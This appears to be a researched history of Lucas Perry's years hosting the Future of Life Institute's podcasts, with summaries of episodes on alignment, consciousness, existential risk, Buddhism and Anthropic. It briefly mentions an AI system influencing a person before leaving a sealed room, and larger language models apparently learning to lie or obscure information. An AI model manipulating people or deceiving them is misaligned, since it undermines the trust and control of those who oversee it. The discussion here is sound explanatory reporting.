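In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Perry more often asked whether a method would work. One proposal was to seal a person in a room with an AI system and set the system's reward to zero as soon as the person left, so that it would have no reason to influence the outside world. Perry objected that the system could plan ahead and influence the person before they left. He accepted Shah's reply that the system would gain nothing by doing so, because nothing the person did after leaving would earn it any reward.

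He also asked about iterated amplification. In this method, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for copies of an AI assistant, and engineers train a faster assistant to imitate the whole team. They repeat the process to get more and more capable assistants. Perry asked why an assistant would stay aligned through each round of training. Shah called this an open problem. The hope was that the team would be smarter than the assistant it was training and so could supervise it.

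Perry said his understanding was that interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, was "nowhere right now" for neural networks, and Shah said that was basically right. Researchers have since traced some of the internal steps by which language models produce answers, though they still can't explain a whole model. Shah had also said in the first part that, without special engineering, AI systems couldn't infer that users want to stay in control and don't want to be lied to. Today's language models can easily output both statements, but that doesn't guarantee they will act accordingly. Neither part of the overview had a section on language models. When Shah returned in November 2021, the Future of Life Institute listed them among the topics, along with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

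Shah's technical overview came back to governance at the end. He was fairly optimistic by the standards of his field, mainly because he expected people to take the problem seriously and coordinate.

### Consciousness with Johnson and Gómez Emilsson

A month later Perry returned to philosophy in the Future of Life Institute's *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2019). Johnson and Gómez Emilsson had co-founded the Qualia Research Institute, which tries to describe conscious experience mathematically. Perry asked about their mission and then about the assumptions behind it. His guests believed that experience is the source of value, and that pleasure and pain are the easiest parts of experience to study first.

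Johnson and Gómez Emilsson thought that a mind's physical construction mattered to whether it was conscious. Their main opponents were functionalists, who think a mind is conscious because of the information processing it carries out, whatever it is made of. Perry briefly took the functionalist side and asked why anyone needed an extra property of experience if information processing could explain everything Johnson and Gómez Emilsson had described.

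Gómez Emilsson replied that there is no objective way to say which algorithm a physical system is running, or even where the system ends. Johnson gave the example of a shaken bag of popcorn. He said someone could interpret the popcorn's movements as the steps of a computation that simulates a brain in agony, and he thought functionalists had no clear way to deny that the bag was suffering. A functionalist might answer that the popcorn would also have to behave correctly if the inputs had been different. Gómez Emilsson anticipated this answer and found it strange that a person's present experience should depend on parts of a machine that aren't doing anything then.

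Perry was also cautious about their claim that experience is unified. He pointed out that experience seems to have many features that turn out not to reflect reality.

The dispute matters for the suffering risks that worried him because his 2018 example assumed that simulated minds could suffer. If Johnson and Gómez Emilsson are right, a computer could run a perfect simulation of a brain in pain and still feel nothing, or feel something quite different.

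### Reception and the end of the series

Gómez Emilsson posted the transcript of *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2019) on his own blog. Shah's research centre, CHAI, announced his first appearance on the series in *Rohin Shah Featured on AI Alignment Podcast* (2018), but credited the podcast to the Future of Humanity Institute, a different organization in Oxford. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment* called the interview "particularly informative", checked their understanding of it in some detail and got a reply. Researchers also argued online about technical points in a 2020 episode with Shah, who joined in to correct some of his own remarks.

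These reactions come from guests, a guest's employer and people who already followed the subject, which suggests that Perry reached the experts he wanted. It is harder to tell whether he also reached many outsiders. He asked listeners to fill in a survey in spring 2019, but the results don't seem to be public.

As far as its published pages show, FLI never announced an end to the series. Its *Our content* lists a January 2020 episode under the old name, and that April FLI still used the name for *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020), in which Shah and Buck Shlegeris updated the earlier overview. The August 2020 interview with Railton seems to mark the change. Perry presented it partly as a sequel to the Singer episode, since Singer had discussed Railton's debate with Parfit. FLI left the series name out of the title, but the phrase "this episode of the AI Alignment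 Podcast" still appeared in the episode notes. By November 2021 Perry was introducing the same kind of interview as the Future of Life Institute Podcast.

There is no published episode count. An older archive page of the Future of Life Institute lists twelve, up to the second part of Shah's overview, and at least five more appeared under the series name by August 2020. If Perry kept up his first-year pace, he had made about 27 by then.

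## The main FLI Podcast and the handover to Gus Docker

Perry took over FLI's general podcast from Ariel Conn in October 2019, when *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2019) announced the handover and thanked Conn for her years as host. At the time, Conn was making *Not Cool*, a short series of interviews with climate experts.

That month, Perry interviewed the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the alignment podcast about Russell's new book on controlling AI. For the general podcast, he also talked to Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist and co-founder of FLI, about Aguirre's book *Cosmological Koans*, which introduces physics through Zen-style puzzles. They discussed space, time, the fact that the universe has no single "now", and what identity might mean for future AI systems, but said little about catastrophe.

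The two shows had attracted listeners with rather different tastes. According to *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020), the general podcast's most popular episodes of 2019 were about the side effects of climate change and about applying AI safety and ethics today. The alignment podcast's most popular were the episode on consciousness and the first part of Rohin Shah's technical overview. Perry brought his interest in philosophy to the general show.

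### The race between power and wisdom

Perry often described the world's situation as a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, an idea he credited to Max Tegmark and others. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode on *The Precipice*, released on 1 April 2020, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord traced the idea to Carl Sagan, who in the 1980s helped work out how nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter.

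Ord had just published a book arguing that humanity is living through its most dangerous period so far. He first argues that the natural risk of extinction is probably below one in a thousand per century, because humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk were one in a hundred, the chance of surviving this long would be about two in a billion. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than one century, so having survived them so far is not as reassuring.

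Perry suggested that slowing the growth of power seemed untenable, so the remaining option was to increase wisdom. Ord agreed, saying that if one country held back, others might run ahead. He added that the few people who cared about the long-term future would probably just annoy everyone else by arguing against technological progress. In 2018 Perry had hoped that people would one day "pull the brakes" on AI. Either he had since lost some of that hope or he was now thinking of technology in general.

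Perry also asked whether "humanity" was the right name for what people should protect, since evolution hasn't stopped and their descendants may be unrecognizable in 10,000 years. He mentioned Nick Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", but Ord objected that this would include a new intelligent species that evolved after humans had died out. Ord sometimes wrote of humanity "or our rightful heirs", who might be digital.

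Perry told listeners that the podcasts had never had a central place for discussion, and that he would start posting episodes on the online forum LessWrong. Episodes about alignment would also go to the more specialized Alignment Forum.

Sam Harris, who had spoken at the Long Beach workshop in 2017, was the guest two months later in the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most* (2020). Perry asked him to name the world's most important problems. Harris chose communication. He said people can't cooperate on anything else until they can agree on basic facts, and the COVID pandemic had shown how bad they were at that. Perry said he hadn't expected this answer, discussed it for a while, and then steered the conversation to his own list, which put existential risk first, then global poverty, animal suffering, and human health and longevity.

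Perry, then 25, said the pandemic was the first time he had felt he was living in human history. It had also made him see civilization as more fragile and trust the US government much less to handle such dangers.

Harris worried less about extinction than about a catastrophe that left the survivors in lasting misery. A disease that killed 70% of those it infected would still leave many survivors, and their lives might be like a mediocre day in the Syrian civil war. Perry asked whether such a future could be permanent, and called this kind of danger a suffering risk. That stretches the term, because a ruined Earth would contain far less suffering than the astronomical amounts Perry had described in 2018. But he was right to ask about permanence, which determines whether Harris's example counts as an existential catastrophe.

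### Perry's interest in awakening

The conversation with Stephen Batchelor, a former monk who teaches a secular form of Buddhism, was further from FLI's usual subjects. Perry introduced FLI's *Stephen Batchelor on Awakening, Embracing Existential Risk, and Secular Buddhism* (2020) as mainly about the wisdom side of the race. He argued that hate, greed and delusion help produce existential risks, so people who want to reduce those risks should also learn how to outgrow these parts of human nature.

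Perry talked more about his own views here than he had with Peter Singer. He opened with a long quotation from Einstein on the illusion of being separate from the rest of the universe. After the recording he added a monologue to explain three Buddhist terms, warning that he was no expert. "Non-self" means that a person has no fixed core. "Emptiness" extends this to all other things, which exist only through causes and conditions and dissolve when those change. "Non-duality" means that the mind constructs the division between oneself and the world. Perry thought that evolution had favoured this division because it helped people survive.

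Batchelor was more cautious. He said that after practising Buddhism full time for 45 years he still had anxieties, bad moods and selfish days, as did the Tibetan lamas and Zen masters he knew well. He distrusted any sharp line between enlightened people and everyone else, and preferred to ask how well a person responds to the situation they are in. Perry then asked whether it was better to make the wise more powerful or the powerful more wise.

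Neither would be enough on its own. Even a calm and generous developer would still be caught in the race Perry had described in 2018. Ord's idea of wisdom accounts for this better because it includes international institutions that help countries escape such traps.

Perry told listeners that the Future of Life Institute's *John Prendergast on Non-dual Awareness and Wisdom for the 21st Century* was a special release, not an FLI Podcast episode, about a direction he was personally passionate about. Prendergast, a psychologist and meditator, led three short exercises, including one in shifting attention from thoughts to awareness of them.

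Perry makes his clearest argument for connecting this work to AI in his introduction. If engineers align AI with ordinary human values, he said, it will probably amplify the blind spots that produced the risks. An aligned system therefore has to be able to improve its values. To check that it is improving them, people need to know what real moral growth looks like, and Perry thought they could learn this from meditation and self-inquiry. He summed this up as a need "to debug ourselves in order to debug AI", though he allowed that technical and political work might be enough.

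The first half of this argument builds on his 2018 remarks about moral blind spots. The second half is harder to accept, because someone who meditates may well learn how a person's outlook changes but still has to judge whether the new outlook is truer than the old one. Batchelor's account of himself and his teachers also suggests that the change can be quite modest.

In 2021 Perry covered subjects on the general show including the repair of the ozone layer, the global economy, and the Pentagon's view of climate change, according to Podm8's episode directory. The directory also lists two episodes with the astronomer Avi Loeb, released on the same day, on UFOs and on possible alien technology. In the Future of Life Institute's *Nicolas Berggruen on the Dynamics of Power, Wisdom, and Ideas* (2021), Perry again described the race between power and wisdom. Berggruen is an investor and philanthropist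 whose institute had co-organized the Long Beach workshop.

### Perry's departure in early 2022

At the start of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) episode *David Chalmers on Reality+*, released on 26 January 2022, Perry announced that he was leaving. He called the news "bitter-sweet" and said he had thought about it a lot. FLI would hire a new host, and he would start his own podcast about wisdom, philosophy, science and technology, with some of the same themes. He promised three more FLI episodes, including a special farewell.

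The interview itself was about virtual reality. Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University known for his work on consciousness, argues that virtual worlds are real and that people can live good lives in them. He also thinks nobody can know that they aren't in a computer simulation. Descartes similarly worried that a demon might be deceiving him about everything.

Chalmers answers that a simulated tree is still a real object. It is digital, but it exists independently of the people who see it and can affect them. So even in a simulation, someone who believes there is a tree outside is right. His argument preserves everyday knowledge, though not knowledge of what trees are ultimately made of.

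Perry suggested that Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows cast by a flame, was already a case of using technology to do philosophy. Chalmers hadn't thought of that, and added that Plato wrote about the invention of writing and had his spokesman Socrates complain that people would stop remembering things, much as some people now complain about smartphones. Perry also asked whether ordinary computers could be conscious and what moral status simulated people would have, which his 2018 example of suffering simulations had left open. Near the end he asked whether Chalmers was a moral realist.

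On 9 February Perry repeated his notice in the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). He told potential applicants for his job that the host chose the guests, did the interviews, and handled production and publication. The contest discussed in the episode offered up to $100,000 in prizes for plausible and hopeful descriptions of the world in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI.

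On 18 February, Jones (2022) wrote in the *FLI February 2022 Newsletter* that Perry would be "moving on from FLI very soon" and wished him well. Perry had spoken only of giving up the host's role, so this made it clearer that he was leaving the institute altogether. Neither he nor Jones gave a reason.

In the same newsletter, FLI advertised for a "Podcast Host and Director", a full-time remote job with a first deadline of 25 February. It wanted someone with a vision for improving the show and "growing its audience" who would also supervise editing and promotion. In 2019 Perry had described podcasting as only one part of his work, alongside grants and the institute's other projects.

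### The Anthropic interview and the missing farewell

Perry also hosted the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, released on 4 March 2022. The Amodeis, who are siblings, had founded the AI company about a year earlier with five colleagues from OpenAI. It had about 35 employees, and its policy team was one and a half people. In November 2026, FLI titled its newsletter "What Anthropic's IPO reveals".

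Daniela Amodei described Anthropic as a "focused research bet". When Perry asked what the bet was, she said the company trained large general-purpose models and did safety research on them, such as studying what happens inside them. Dario Amodei compared the models to infrastructure. In his view, they start out blank and probably unaligned, and what matters is what researchers then do with them.

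Perry asked whether this work had anything to do with existential safety. Dario Amodei thought the argument that powerful AI might threaten humanity was plausible enough to take seriously, but he doubted that talking about it a lot was useful. He preferred to study current models that already had some of the same worrying properties.

One of these was sudden change. As a model grows, its average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly, but some abilities can appear abruptly. A model with five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got the sum right 70 or 80% of the time. He thought this might be a small-scale version of the abrupt jump people feared as AI approached human level. Part of the jump in arithmetic scores could come from the test, though, because marking a whole sum right or wrong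 gives no credit for closer answers.

Daniela Amodei had said that some larger models seemed to have learned to lie unintentionally, and Perry then asked what it means for a model to lie. She replied that lying normally implies intention, which she didn't think the models had, but that they could still obscure information from someone who thought they were knowledgeable. Perry also returned to one of his oldest concerns and asked how safety work fits into a race towards more powerful AI.

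Perry repeated his departure notice at the start of the episode but no longer mentioned a farewell. He ended by thanking his guests and promising to include some links. The Podm8 directory lists two episodes after the one with Chalmers, not three, and then nothing until 6 October. As far as the public record shows, the farewell episode never came out. There is no clear public record of Perry's own podcast either.

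The show was probably silent for seven months, although a list of episodes on the Future of Life Institute podcast site dates a conversation with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson to 22 April 2022, in the middle of the gap. This appears to be the Future of Life Institute's *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2020), which came out in the alignment series in January 2020. The same list dates Perry's interview with Yuval Noah Harari and Tegmark to April 2020, although FLI had announced it as the last conversation of 2019.

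### Gus Docker's relaunch

Gus Docker introduced himself as the new host in one sentence at the start of the Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (6 October 2022). He had combined philosophy with computer science at the University of Copenhagen and is involved in Effective Altruism Denmark, according to the institute's profile *Gus Docker*. Like Perry, he came to the job through philosophy and effective altruism.

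Reiner, a former Pentagon and White House official, explained the systems leaders use to control nuclear weapons. The American system is made up of more than 200 separate ones. He thought making such systems more reliable could let countries manage with fewer warheads. Docker asked whether a country that modernizes its system pushes its rivals to do the same, and whether communication between nuclear powers could ever do harm. Reiner said leaders had sometimes tried to use hotlines to manipulate each other, but he still thought communication reduced risk.

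Docker's next two guests, Brian Toon and Alan Robock, discussed nuclear winter, and his fourth, Ajeya Cotra, discussed forecasting AI that could transform society. Perry's last four episodes had covered AGI safety research, virtual reality, the worldbuilding contest and Anthropic. Nuclear weapons, Perry's first subject at FLI, were again a main topic of the show.

This may have had more to do with the news than with the new host. Russia was at war in Ukraine, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022) opened with a campaign against nuclear escalation. It also offered at least $3 million for research on the effects of nuclear war. Further down, under the heading "The FLI Podcast is back!", it announced the relaunch without naming Docker.

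The pace changed more clearly. Docker released four episodes in October, as many as Perry had released from November 2021 to his last episode in March. Docker continued weekly through November, partly by giving Cotra three episodes and the economist Robin Hanson two.

As of 2026, Docker is still host and director, according to the Future of Life Institute's *About* page, and FLI describes the podcast as weekly. Its stated scope still includes biotechnology and nuclear weapons, but the twelve newest episodes on the podcast's site in mid-2026 were all about AI. Their subjects included companion apps, family life, cancer research and the difficulty of testing new models. In one episode, Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group Control AI, argued for a global ban on superintelligence. Perry and Ord had thought this kind of effort to hold back technology unpromising in 2020.
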